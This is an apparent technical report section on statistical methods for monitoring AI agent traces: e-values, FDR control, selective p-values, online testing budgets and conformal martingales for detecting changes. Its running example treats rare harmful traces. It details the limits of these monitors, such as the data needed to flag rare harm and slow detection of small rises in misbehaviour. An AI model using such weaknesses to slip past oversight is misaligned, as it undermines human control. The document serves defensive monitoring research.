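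E-values can be used in place of p-values. An e-value for a benign trace is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1, so a large one is evidence that the trace is not benign. The e-BH procedure finds the largest k for which at least k of the m traces have an e-value of at least m/(αk), and flags those traces. It needs no assumption about how the e-values depend on one another. If e-BH flags R traces, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR). Each false alarm adds 1/R to the FDP, and 1/R is at most α/m times that trace's e-value. The expected e-values of the benign traces add up to at most m, so the FDR, which is the expected FDP, is at most α.

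A conformal e-value is zero for traces below a threshold T, which the procedure computes from the scores. For traces at or above T, it is

(n + 1) / (1 + number of benign reference scores ≥ T).

With n benign traces, the e-value can be at most n + 1. To flag five of 50,000 traces at an FDR of 20%, e-BH needs e-values of at least 50,000, so the team again needs at least 49,999 benign traces. E-values handle dependence better, but they don't reduce the data required for rare harm.

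Lee and colleagues tested the single-model version on simulated data with only 150 reference items, where 20% or 40% of the new items were outliers. It found more outliers than split calibration or AdaDetect in every setting, and AdaDetect did worst. They then tested separate models on malicious prompts to language models, with 2,000 benign prompts for reference and 20 malicious ones in each batch of 100. An enhanced form of e-BH generally found more malicious prompts than split calibration did, even when split calibration used whichever of twelve models was best in hindsight. The results are promising for small reference sets, but malicious prompts were 2,000 times as common in the second test as harmful traces are in the running example.

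E-values can also make the alerts depend less on how the logs were split. When a team trains a score on a random part of its benign logs, another random split can give different alerts, and someone could keep splitting until the list looked right. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, repeat the analysis over many splits, average each trace's e-values and apply e-BH to the averages. The calibration traces and benign new traces remain exchangeable within each split, and averaging preserves the limit on the e-values' expected values. In a simulated example, combining ten splits gave much the same discoveries each time the procedure was run, while the discoveries from single splits varied.

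The drawback is that a trace gets an e-value of zero in each split where it falls below the threshold. Suppose the team has the minimum of 49,999 calibration traces in each of ten splits, and one of the five harmful traces falls below the threshold in one split. Its average e-value is then at most 45,000, which is below the 50,000 it needs. The other four would now need 62,500 each, which is more than they can reach, so the team flags nothing.

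### Weeks with no harmful traces

In a week with no harmful traces, every alert is false. The FDP is 100% if there is any alert and zero if there is none, so the FDR is the probability of raising at least one alert. Controlling the FDR at 20% keeps that probability at or below 20%, but it does not mean that four out of five alerts in such a week will be real.

The actual probability can be lower because conformal p-values are always multiples of 1/(n + 1). Marandon and colleagues show that the FDR equals α times the benign share when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. In the running example, that expression equals 1 with 249,999 calibration traces, and the chance of an alert in a harmless week is exactly 20%. With 49,999 calibration traces, the chance is about 3%, since at least five of the week's benign traces would have to score near the very top.

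The FDR can be low even when almost every alert was false. If the monitor's scores were random numbers, BH would raise no alerts in most weeks, and each of those weeks would have an FDP of zero. In the remaining weeks, nearly all the alerts would be false. The FDR would still be at most 20%, so a team also has to look at how often it finds anything.

If the team ran BH every day on about 7,100 traces, it would need only about 36,000 calibration traces, instead of 250,000, for a single harmful trace to be able to trigger an alert. But about half of all days would have no harmful traces, and the chance of a false alert on each of those days could be as high as 20%. The guarantee would hold for each day's batch, but not for the week's alerts as a whole.

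A particular team's average may be above the target even over many weeks, because the guarantee also averages over calibration sets. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations with 1,000 calibration items, the FDR exceeded its 10% target for 31% of the calibration sets. Calibration-conditional p-values, described in the last section, reduced that share to at most 2%. However, at 90% confidence they also reduced the share of anomalies found from 55.7% to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration items, the share found fell only from 60.8% to 48.1%.

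The guarantee also applies only to the full list of alerts. Traces near the cut-off are usually more likely to be benign than those at the top, so an FDR of 20% doesn't mean that the last trace on the list has an 80% chance of being harmful. The guarantee doesn't apply to a subset of the list either. If the team pages its security staff only for alerts that involve passwords, most of those pages could be false even though the FDR of the whole list is 20%.

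## Selective p-values for a flagged trace or stretch of log

An FDR guarantee covers a whole list of alerts, but a reviewer usually wants to know how strong the evidence is for a single alert. An ordinary p-value overstates that evidence because the monitor picked the trace for its high score. A selective p-value corrects for this. It is the probability that a benign trace would look at least this extreme, given that the monitor flagged it.

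Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution and the monitor flags any score above 2.33, which is the top 1%. A flagged trace scores 2.5. A benign trace has a 0.0062 chance of scoring that high, so the ordinary p-value is about 0.006. But no trace scoring below 2.33 could have reached the queue, and a benign trace has a 0.0099 chance of scoring above 2.33. The selective p-value is therefore

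0.0062 / 0.0099 ≈ 0.63.

Nearly two-thirds of the benign traces in the queue score 2.5 or more, so the score gives the reviewer almost no information beyond the alert itself. The trace would have to score 3.29 to get a selective p-value of 0.05.

In this simple case, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold. About 25 of the week's 500 benign flagged traces will have a selective p-value of 0.05 or less, and the same 25 would remain if the team raised its threshold to 3.29. A selective p-value limits how many benign flagged traces pass the test, but not what share of the passing traces are benign. Even if all four harmful traces also passed, 86% of the confirmed alerts would be false.

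Applying the BH procedure to the 504 flagged traces would not avoid this. Confirming four of them at an FDR of 20% requires selective p-values of at most 0.2 × 4/504, or about 0.0016. That corresponds to an ordinary p-value of 0.000016, the limit BH would set for four traces in the full batch of 50,000. Selective p-values are more useful when the test uses different information from the flag, or when the monitor has selected something more complicated than a single high score.

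### How to condition on the selection

In *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) worked out a general method for data with normally distributed noise. They developed it for the lasso, a regression method that picks a few predictors out of many, but the same steps work for other selections.

Let y be a list of measurements, such as the average suspicion score in each hour. The method assumes that y is normally distributed with an unknown mean and a known covariance matrix Σ. The quantity to test must be a linear contrast, ηᵀy, which is a weighted sum of the measurements, such as one hour's average minus the average of all the other hours. The selection must be equivalent to a set of linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b. For example, "hour 3 had the highest average" qualifies because it means that hour 3's average was at least as high as each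 other hour's.

The next step is to separate the contrast from everything else in the data. Let

c = Ση / (ηᵀΣη) and z = y − c(ηᵀy).

The remainder z is independent of the contrast. If z stays fixed and the contrast takes some other value t, the data become z + ct, so varying t moves the data along a straight line. Each inequality then turns into a limit on t alone. The tightest lower and upper limits are

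V⁻ = the largest value of [bⱼ − (Az)ⱼ] / (Ac)ⱼ among rows j where (Ac)ⱼ is negative,

V⁺ = the smallest value of the same ratio among rows where (Ac)ⱼ is positive.

The selection would have come out the same for every t between V⁻ and V⁺, and for no other t. Given the selection, the contrast therefore follows a normal distribution cut off at these two limits. If the null hypothesis is that the contrast has a true mean of zero, and σ² = ηᵀΣη, then the one-sided selective p-value for an observed contrast t is

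p = [Φ(V⁺/σ) − Φ(t/σ)] / [Φ(V⁺/σ) − Φ(V⁻/σ)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With V⁻ = 2.33, no upper limit and σ = 1, a score of 2.5 gives 0.63 as before. Some selections leave several separate intervals for t, and the calculation then counts only the probability inside them.

When the null hypothesis is true, this p-value has exactly a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less, for each possible selection and each possible z. The average over all selections and values of z is therefore also 5%, so controlling the error rate given the selection also controls it overall. The reverse is not true, since an ordinary p-value can have the right error rate across all traces and the wrong one among flagged traces. Lee and colleagues similarly prove that if each confidence interval has at most a 5% chance of missing its target given the selection, then on average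 at most 5% of the reported intervals miss.

The same averaging argument shows that inference stays valid when a statistician conditions on more than the selection itself. For the lasso, Lee and colleagues can condition only on which predictors were chosen, or also on whether each one had a positive or negative effect. The extra condition leaves a single interval for t, which greatly reduces computation, but it also leaves less information for inference, so the confidence intervals tend to be wider.

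Confidence intervals can also be very wide when the observed value is close to a limit. Suppose a trace's score is an underlying level plus standard normal noise. For the trace at 2.5, the ordinary 95% interval for the underlying level runs from 0.5 to 4.5. After conditioning on the flag, it runs from about −19 to 3.9, because a very low level is also consistent with a score that only just passed. For a trace at 4.0, the conditional interval runs from 1.4 to 6.0, close to the ordinary 2.0 to 6.0.

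Lee and colleagues saw both effects in data on diabetes patients, where the lasso chose four predictors. Correcting for selection barely changed the intervals for the strong predictors, but one predictor that had looked significant no longer did. Choosing predictors on one half of the data and testing them on the other half gave intervals about 1.4 times as wide for the strong predictors.

### Tests for particular anomaly detectors

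Using this method with an anomaly detector requires working out the values of t for which the detector would have flagged the same thing. Researchers have done this for several detectors, and the resulting tests have generally kept the false positive rate near a 5% target.

RANSAC is one of the simpler cases. It fits a regression line to many random subsets of the data, keeps the line that passes close to the most points, and flags the rest. *Controllable RANSAC-based Anomaly Detection via Hypothesis Testing* (Le, Ho and Vo, 2024) compared three ways of treating the flagged points. Accepting every flag gave a false positive rate of 100%. Ordinary p-values reduced it to 23–25%, and selective p-values to 4–5%.

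Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Test for Diffusion-Based Anomaly Localization via Selective Inference*, tested flagged regions of images. Their detector uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a normal-looking version of an image, and flags the pixels where the two versions differ most. The test then compares the average brightness of the flagged region with the same region in a normal reference image. They tried it on four types of industrial product and on brain scans:

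| Images | False positive rate, ordinary test | False positive rate, selective test | Anomalies confirmed, selective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 46% | 4% | 18% |
| Cable | 88% | 2% | 40% |
| Grid | 82% | 6% | 34% |
| Transistor | 86% | 8% | 28% |
| Brain scans | 59% | 5% | 28% |

The selective test missed most of the anomalies, but a Bonferroni correction missed all of them. This comparison overstates the selective test's advantage for monitoring logs. Katsuoka and colleagues multiplied each p-value by the number of regions the detector could have flagged, which for an image of 4,096 pixels has more than 1,200 digits. Eight weeks of logs contain only about 900,000 unbroken stretches of whole hours. After a Bonferroni correction for all of them, a stretch would need to be about 5.3 standard deviations above normal to be significant at the 5% level, which a serious incident might well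 reach.

Other detectors flag items that are far from the normal data or that fit into no group. *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that measures the distance from a new item to its k-th nearest normal item. The paper's test conditions on which normal items are the nearest neighbours and on the distance exceeding the threshold. It kept false positives at or below 5% on ten tabular datasets and ten types of industrial image, while ordinary p-values did not, and Bonferroni again had almost no power. However, Niihori and colleagues chose the ten image types from fifteen because those ten seemed to follow a Gaussian distribution, so the result is weak evidence about data that do not.

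Nguyen, Duong and Vo (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Clustering-based Anomaly Detection*, did the same for DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense areas and treats the rest as anomalies. Their test kept the false positive rate below 5% in simulations with up to 200 points. On three real datasets, they compared only the p-values from two versions of their method, so the error rate on real data is unknown.

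The Deep SVDD detector that Cao and colleagues studied is the closest of these to a modern monitor, because it scores items with a neural network. The network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is linear within each one. Along the line of possible data, the anomaly score in each region is then a quadratic function of t, so finding where the item would still be flagged means solving one quadratic inequality per region. The test uses the raw input instead of the network's score, adding up the absolute differences between the flagged item and the average of some normal reference items.

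This test kept the false positive rate close to 5% on the same data where ordinary p-values had failed, and in simulations where the noise was skewed or had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Between 5 and 20 reference items were enough, although the method also needs separate normal data to estimate the covariance. Computing one p-value for a small image patch took 10 to 46 seconds on an older graphics processor, depending on the depth of the network. At that speed, a week's 504 alerts would take a manageable 1.4 to 6.5 hours.

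The null hypothesis is a more serious problem for agent logs. Cao and colleagues assume that all normal items share one underlying signal and differ only by noise, and they test whether the flagged item has that signal too. This may be reasonable for patches of the same carpet, but benign agent tasks differ in more than noise. A database migration looks unlike the average coding task, so the test could correctly find a difference and the alert would still be a false alarm. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the p-value as a measure of abnormality in any deeper sense. The nearest-neighbour test does not assume a single normal signal, but a benign trace will still rarely match the average of its neighbours exactly.

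### A threshold taken from the same logs

Cao and colleagues treat the detector as frozen and the threshold as fixed at the 95th percentile of scores on separate training data. The team in the running example instead set its threshold at the top 1% of the same 400,000 traces it wants to judge. A flagged trace was therefore selected because it ranked in the top 4,000, not because it scored above a fixed threshold.

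If the scores are independent and the team tests only the trace's own score, this changes very little. With all the other scores held fixed, the trace stays in the top 4,000 as long as it scores above the highest-scoring unflagged trace. That unflagged trace's score becomes the lower limit V⁻, and in such a large log it will be almost the same as the threshold.

The problem is harder if the test compares the flagged trace with an average of other traces from the same logs. Changing t then also changes those other traces, their scores and the threshold, so the selection event has to include a comparison between the flagged trace and each of the other 399,999. Niihori and colleagues deal with a smaller version of this problem. Their detector can try several values of k and keep the one that gives the highest anomaly score, and they add one inequality for each rejected value. Nguyen and colleagues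 say their method could also account for settings chosen from the data if linear or quadratic inequalities describe the whole selection process. Ranking traces by a Deep SVDD score would meet that condition, since comparing two quadratic scores gives another quadratic inequality, but solving 399,999 of them in every region for every alert would be impractical.

If the team also trained the network on these logs, the selection event would have to include the training. In principle, the team would have to retrain the network for every value of t to see whether it still flagged the trace. Setting the threshold and training the network on separate logs avoids these problems.

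### Judging a flagged stretch of log

The general method can also test the worst hour in a log. Suppose the team standardises the hourly average scores so that in normal operation they are independent with a standard normal distribution. The worst of the 1,344 hours has a value of 4.0. The selection event is that this hour had the highest value, so the lower limit is the second-highest value. If the second-highest value is 3.0, the selective p-value is 0.000032/0.00135, or 0.023. If it is 3.9, the selective p-value is 0.66.

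The second result arises because the test measures only how far the worst hour stands out, given that it ranked first and given the values of the other hours. An incident that lasts two hours can therefore leave the worse hour with a large selective p-value, even though two very bad hours are stronger evidence of trouble than one.

Tests for change points, moments when the average level of a series shifts, work similarly. Cao and colleagues list several selective tests for them, published from 2017 onwards. In the simplest, the contrast is the average after the change minus the average before it, and the selection event is that the algorithm placed the change at that moment. A flagged stretch has a change point at each end. If the last hour of a twelve-hour stretch was only just high enough to be included, the algorithm nearly chose the eleven-hour version, and the observed value will be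 close to the lower limit. The test then has little power even if something clearly went wrong in the other eleven hours.

There is a simpler way to judge a flagged stretch, which is to compare the worst window in the log with the worst window in benign logs. The team repeats its whole search on each benign log and computes

p = (1 + number of benign logs whose worst window is at least as bad) / (1 + number of benign logs).

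This is the conformal p-value again, with a whole searched period as the unit. It requires neither a normal distribution nor a description of the selection event. The search can be of any complexity, with windows of any length, as long as it is the same for every log and nobody adjusts it along the way. If the team searches one day for its worst hour, it can use the other 55 days of its eight weeks for comparison, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/56, or 0.018. If it searches all eight weeks at once, it needs 19 other eight-week logs, nearly three years of traffic, to reach a p-value of 0.05.

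A team with only one log can make its own comparison logs by shuffling. It randomly assigns the 400,000 traces to the 1,344 hours, keeping the number of traces in each hour the same, and records the number of alerts in the worst hour. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. An hour with ten alerts, which looked striking on its own, gets a p-value of about 0.7, and an hour would need thirteen alerts to get below 0.05. The p-values remain valid even though the team tuned the threshold on the same logs, because shuffling changes neither the scores nor the threshold.

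Shuffling assumes that the traces are exchangeable, which is a strong assumption within a log. If an agent retries a failing migration forty times in an hour, a benign log may contain a burst of forty similar scores, which shuffling scatters across eight weeks. The shuffled logs will then contain fewer bursts than ordinary benign logs, so the p-value for a harmless burst will be too small.

### Splitting one observation by adding noise

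Keeping separate logs for testing does not help a team that wants to test the very trace or hour it flagged. Data fission gets around this by splitting the information in a single observation. Suppose the score X is normally distributed with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ. The team draws random noise W with mean zero and the same standard deviation, and forms two new scores:

U = X + γW and V = X − W/γ.

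The covariance of U and V is σ² − σ² = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. The team decides what to flag from U alone and tests it with V. The ordinary p-value for V is then valid however complicated the selection was. The team chooses γ in advance, and a larger γ leaves less information for flagging and more for the test.

The added noise makes harmful traces harder to find. Suppose benign scores are standard normal and a harmful trace scores 4 on average, with the same spread. With γ = 1, a threshold that flags 1% of benign traces on U also flags 69% of harmful ones. A test of V at the 5% level then confirms 88% of those, or 61% of all harmful traces. If the team flagged on X without noise and used the selective p-value, it would confirm 76% with the same overall FPR of 0.05%. Data fission is a poor choice for a single score with a simple threshold. It makes more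 sense when the selection is too complicated to describe with inequalities.

A version for counts suits alerts better. The team assigns each trace at random to one of two halves, searches one half for the worst hour, and tests that hour in the other half. If the traces are independent, so are the two halves, and the team doesn't have to assume a normal distribution. An ordinary hour averages 1.5 alerts in the test half and has five or more about 2% of the time, so five alerts there would be fair evidence that the rate had gone up. But the search half has only half the alerts, so the team is more likely to pick the wrong hour. A harmless burst of repeated attempts at one task can also show up in both halves.

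### Scores from a language-model judge

The exact method does not work for monitors that are language models. The derivation by Cao and colleagues requires a piecewise linear network, and they say it does not cover self-attention, layer normalisation or the smooth activation function GELU, all of which are common in language models. Another obstacle is that a trace is text, and most points along the line z + ct would not correspond to any text.

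The team could treat the judge's scores as the data. The selection event would be simple again, but the scores would not be normally distributed, and some judges use only about ten different values. Averaging or counting over an hour brings the distribution closer to normal, but not in the tail, which determines the p-value of an extreme hour. For example, an hour with ten alerts instead of the usual three is about four standard deviations above the mean. Its true probability is about 0.001, roughly forty times what the normal distribution gives. Data fission with normal noise also depends on normality, because U and V are independent only if X is normal and the team knows its standard deviation.

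It is also unclear what the noise in a judge's score represents. Running the judge several times on one trace often gives different scores, and their average may be roughly normally distributed. The team could use this variation to test whether the judge's typical score for that trace is above the threshold or whether one run happened to score high. However, a benign trace that consistently scores above the threshold would still be flagged.

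Conditioning on the flag is still possible with ranks in place of normal distributions. Take the team's 49,999 benign calibration traces, with the threshold at the 500th largest score, so that 499 of them score above it. A new benign trace that the monitor flags is in the top 500 of all 50,000. By exchangeability it is equally likely to hold any of those 500 places, if there are no ties. Its selective p-value is therefore

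p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / 500.

The judge can be any model, and the formula already accounts for choosing the threshold from the calibration scores. The formula does not apply to a threshold the team chose after looking at the new trace.

As in the normal case, using the same score for the flag and the test is equivalent to setting a stricter threshold. The team can do better by giving flagged traces to a second judge, perhaps a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on everything. It also runs this judge on the 499 benign calibration traces above the threshold, and ranks the new trace's second score among theirs. This p-value is valid for the same reason, even if the two judges' scores are closely related. If the team acts only when a flagged trace outscores all 499, a benign trace has a 1% chance of being flagged and then a 1 in 500 chance of passing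 the second test. The overall FPR is 1 in 50,000, or about one false alarm a week.

Using two judges takes as many benign traces as a single judge would need for this FPR, because the 499 comparison traces come from the same 49,999. The second judge improves detection only if it can separate harmful traces from benign ones that the first judge flagged. Two judges built on the same model may well misjudge the same migrations. As with any calibration set, reviewers have to check the comparison traces for harmful ones, and the team has to freeze the second judge's prompt before running it on them.

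## Guarantees for alerts that arrive one at a time

The BH procedure needs the whole batch, so a harmful trace from Monday may not raise an alert until the end of the week. A team that wants to act within minutes has to decide about each trace as it arrives, and every decision is another chance for a false alarm.

Drift detectors have the same problem. These programs regularly compare incoming data with a reference sample and raise an alert when the two differ. Suppose the team compares each day's monitor scores with those from the calibration week, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%. If the team tracks twenty features of its traffic this way, it should expect 73 false alarms a year.

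*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop study, compared false alarms from five common detectors under this kind of continuous monitoring. The population stability index (PSI), which compares how a batch and a reference sample are distributed across several bins, often raised false alarms on small batches but was much more reliable above about 200 samples. A likely reason is that people usually compare the PSI with a fixed cut-off, such as 0.1, whatever the batch size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 samples and 0.045 for 200. Three other detectors fluctuated at all batch sizes but were more reliable than the PSI on small ones. A Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes.

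A Bonferroni correction also requires knowing how many checks there will be, and a deployed monitor has no end date. Statisticians have developed two kinds of methods that avoid this requirement. In one, each alert increases the false-alarm probability available to later tests, and the other accumulates evidence across checks.

### A budget that alerts refill

Foster and Stine introduced alpha-investing in 2008. In this method, the team starts with a budget of error probability and uses some of it to test each trace. If the team tests a trace at level 0.01, the monitor raises an alert when the trace's p-value is 0.01 or less. Each alert adds to the budget, because a limit on the share of false alerts allows more false alerts when there are more alerts overall.

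Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, set out a widely used rule of this kind called LORD++. Let α be the target FDR and s₀ the starting budget. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be positive numbers that never increase and add up to 1, and let τⱼ be the position of the j-th alert. The level for trace t is

αₜ = s₀γₜ + (α − s₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α(γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …),

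counting only alerts before t. The first alert therefore earns α − s₀ and each later one earns α, and the rule spreads these earnings over the traces that follow.

The levels sum to at most α times the number of alerts, or α if there are none. A benign trace tested at level αₜ causes a false alarm with probability at most αₜ, so the sum of the levels is a conservative estimate of the number of false alarms. Dividing this sum by the number of alerts gives an estimated FDP of at most α. The true FDR is also at most α if the p-values of benign traces are independent of one another and of the p-values of harmful traces.

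Suppose the ten p-values from the BH example arrive one at a time. The target is again 20%, the starting budget is 10%, and γⱼ is proportional to 1/j^1.6, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

| Order of arrival | p-value | Level | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.044 | No |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.014 | No |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.049 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.105 | No |
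| 6 | 0.071 | 0.039 | No |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.022 | No |
| 8 | 0.052 | 0.014 | No |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.010 | No |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.008 | No |

The levels add up to 0.313, which gives an estimated FDP of about 16% for the two alerts. BH raised four alerts on the same p-values because it uses all ten at once. The order of arrival also matters. The trace with a p-value of 0.071 would have raised an alert if it had arrived fifth. The trace with a p-value of 0.004 would not have raised one if it had arrived fifth after four traces without an alert, because the level would have fallen to 0.0033.

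### Why the budget runs dry

In the running example, harmful traces are about 10,000 traces apart. With the same settings and no alerts, the level at the 10,000th trace is about 1 in 57 million. A conformal p-value can get that low only with 57 million calibration traces, or 22 years of logs. Even if the team could calibrate on all 400,000 of its logged traces, no trace after the first 450 or so (an hour and a half of traffic) could raise an alert. An alert in that time would extend the budget by only another hour or two.

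Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, address this problem, which researchers call alpha-death. Choosing numbers γ that shrink more slowly helps a little, but it leaves less to spend on the early traces. Their solution is to forget old decisions gradually. They multiply the weight of every past alert by a factor d, slightly below 1, each time a new trace arrives. If V is the weighted number of false alarms and R the weighted number of alerts, they bound the expected value of V/(R + η), where η is a small positive constant. The level becomes

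αₜ = αη × max(γₜ, 1 − d) + α × (sum of d^(t − τⱼ) × γₜ₋τⱼ over past alerts).

This level never falls below αη(1 − d), however long ago the last alert was.

How useful the guarantee is depends on d. Suppose the team sets η to 1 and d to 1 − 1/50,000, which gives the rule a memory of roughly a week. At a target of 20%, the lowest level is 1 in 250,000. The team then needs 249,999 calibration traces, the same number that BH needs before a single harmful trace can raise an alert. While the level stays at this minimum, the team should expect about one false alarm every five weeks.

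If d is 0.99, the value Rebjock and colleagues used in their simulations, the rule's memory covers about 100 traces, or 20 minutes of traffic. The lowest level rises to 0.002, and the team would get at least 100 false alarms and at most five true alerts a week. More than 95% of its alerts would be false, yet the guarantee would hold, because most 20-minute periods contain no alerts and count as zero.

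In those simulations, each stream had 20,000 observations, and between 0.01% and 90% of them were anomalies. As anomalies became rarer, the ordinary rules stopped detecting them, while the rules with decaying memory still detected a substantial fraction. The weighted rate stayed under control, but the ordinary FDR rose. The rules with decaying memory balanced missed anomalies against false alarms about as well as a fixed p-value threshold, but they also let a team choose its error target in advance without labelled data.

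Nearby traces may also depend on one another, for instance when an agent retries a task. Dividing the levels by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t protects against any dependence but makes them even smaller. Rebjock and colleagues instead assume that each p-value depends only on the previous L, and they wait L traces before letting an alert raise the level. This version controls only a modified rate, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alerts plus η. Ordinary conformal p-values violate the assumption because they share a calibration set, which makes them dependent however far apart they are.

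### Reviewers' verdicts as feedback

LORD++ counts every test against the budget because it has no information about which traces were benign. Once a reviewer confirms that a trace was harmful, its test cannot have caused a false alarm, so the method of Lu and colleagues returns that test's level to the budget. For each confirmed harmful trace j, tested at level αⱼ, the method adds γₜ₋ⱼαⱼ to the level for each later trace t. In the ten-trace example, confirming both alerts immediately would raise the fifth level from 0.105 to 0.129.

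The method works even if only alerts get verdicts and the verdicts arrive late. It keeps the FDR guarantee under the same independence conditions as LORD++, and a version for local dependence controls the ratio of expected values. But it helps little in the running example. If the team tests a harmful trace at a level of 1 in 250,000, confirming it adds 0.000004 to the budget, while the alert itself already adds as much as 0.2.

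Lu and colleagues tested their methods on four real datasets in which the cases to find were much more common, making up 25% to 69% of the data. The target FDR was 30%. In the dataset where these cases were rarest, the task was to find people with high incomes. Their best method found 15% of them, and the best rule without feedback found 3%. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because their methods also used verdicts to choose the best of three scoring models as they went along, while LORD++ and its closest competitor used one picked at random each time.

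Feedback can also remove the dependence between conformal p-values. The team ranks each new trace against the calibration set, then adds it to the set once a reviewer confirms that it is benign. If the benign traces are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, their p-values are then independent. But the proof requires an immediate verdict on every trace, including those that raised no alert. The team in the running example reviews only about 1% of its traces. It could assume that the rest are benign and would mislabel only one a week, but the guarantee would no longer be exact.

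### Evidence that can be checked at any time

A test martingale measures the accumulated evidence that the stream as a whole has changed. To build one, the team ranks each new trace's score among all the scores so far, including its own, and breaks ties at random. The p-value is the trace's relative position in this ranking, counting from the most suspicious, with a random fraction that spreads it evenly between 0 and 1. If the traces are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The team needs no labels, and the stream may contain harmful traces as long as their share doesn't change.

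The team then bets against the p-values being uniform. It starts with one unit of wealth and multiplies it after each trace by a factor that is large for small p-values but averages 1 for uniform ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues include the classic example in their package, the power martingale:

Mₙ = product of ε × pᵢ^(ε − 1), for i from 1 to n,

where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, each factor is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. A single small p-value therefore proves little, but eleven in a row at 0.1 would raise the wealth from 1 to 154.

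By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. If the team raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, it has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every trace for years. This is because no betting strategy has a positive expected profit in a fair game. If a gambler who started with one unit had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, stopping there would give a positive expected profit.

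The bound requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, and p-values from one fixed calibration set don't meet this requirement. Over a long enough stream, even a tiny error in that set can make the wealth grow and cause a false alarm. The team therefore has to rank each trace against a growing set.

An alarm from a test martingale is evidence that the stream has changed, but it doesn't identify a harmful trace. A new customer whose agents run longer tasks could trigger an alarm. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) simulated three changes in a system's scores that didn't affect its error rate. A conformal test martingale raised alarms in 14%, 96% and 97% of the runs. These alarms were correct because the scores had changed, but a reviewer looking for misbehaviour would have found nothing.

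### The average time between false alarms

A team may accept occasional false alarms if they are far enough apart. The average run length is the expected number of traces until the first false alarm in a stream that never changes. At 50,000 traces a week, an average run length of one year is 2.6 million traces.

This target is incompatible with a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If that chance is at most 1%, at least 99% of unchanged streams never trigger an alarm, so the average run length is infinite. A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

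Detectors for this target discard evidence from before a possible change. The CUSUM detector divides the current wealth by its lowest value so far and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches γ. The Shiryaev-Roberts detector instead divides the current wealth by its value at each earlier starting point and raises an alarm when the sum of these ratios reaches γ. Both have an average run length of at least γ because they are e-detectors, which are running measures of evidence whose expected value, whenever the team stops, is at most the expected number of traces seen so far. If the team stops when the measure reaches γ, it must therefore have seen at least γ traces on average.

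A detector with a long average run length can still often raise false alarms early. For example, it could raise one on the first trace half the time and run for two years the other half. The detectors in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) avoid this because their chance of a false alarm within the first m traces is also at most m/γ. With γ set at 2.6 million, the chance of one in the first week is at most 1.9%.

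### How quickly a change can be detected

The power martingale is very slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm of its wealth falls by about 0.19 per trace on average while nothing changes. After one day, or about 7,100 traces, the wealth is around 10^−600, and it has to recover from there before the martingale can raise an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, with older conformal martingales, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the number of traces before the change. With the older conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, the delay can grow as √γ.

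The method solves this by starting a new martingale at every trace and combining them with fixed weights. If the weights add up to at most 1 and the team raises an alarm when the weighted sum reaches 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If every weight is 1 and the alarm threshold is γ, the average run length is at least γ. The method also mixes many betting strategies and uses recent ranks to estimate which scores have become more common, so the team doesn't have to know what the change will look like.

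For a change after T traces, the delay is then about

(log T)/D or (log γ)/D,

depending on which kind of false alarm the team limits. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution after the change differs from the one before. Both formulas give the leading term for large T or γ. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no detector with the same kind of guarantee can improve on this term for late changes, even if someone designs it for the two distributions in question.

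In the running example, suppose a change comes after a year and the team limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by 1.2 standard deviations, D is 0.72 and the formula gives a detection delay of about 21 traces, or four minutes. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,000 traces, or ten hours, to detect. If harmful traces double from five to ten a week, detection takes about 380,000 traces, or nearly eight weeks, even with a monitor that separates harmful traces perfectly. Martingales on the scores are therefore better suited to detecting a new model or a new kind of customer than a small rise in rare misbehaviour, which they detect poorly.

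Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated the 1.2 standard deviation change with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm. Their method detected the latest changes about 350 times faster than the older martingale. In 1,000 streams without a change, both methods' false alarm rates stayed below the limit. These simulations used a simplified version with one betting strategy and no learning, so they don't test the algorithm that the optimality proof covers. The simplified version needs one update per trace. The full algorithm, as they write it, would need about 1.25 billion updates to process the 50,000th trace.

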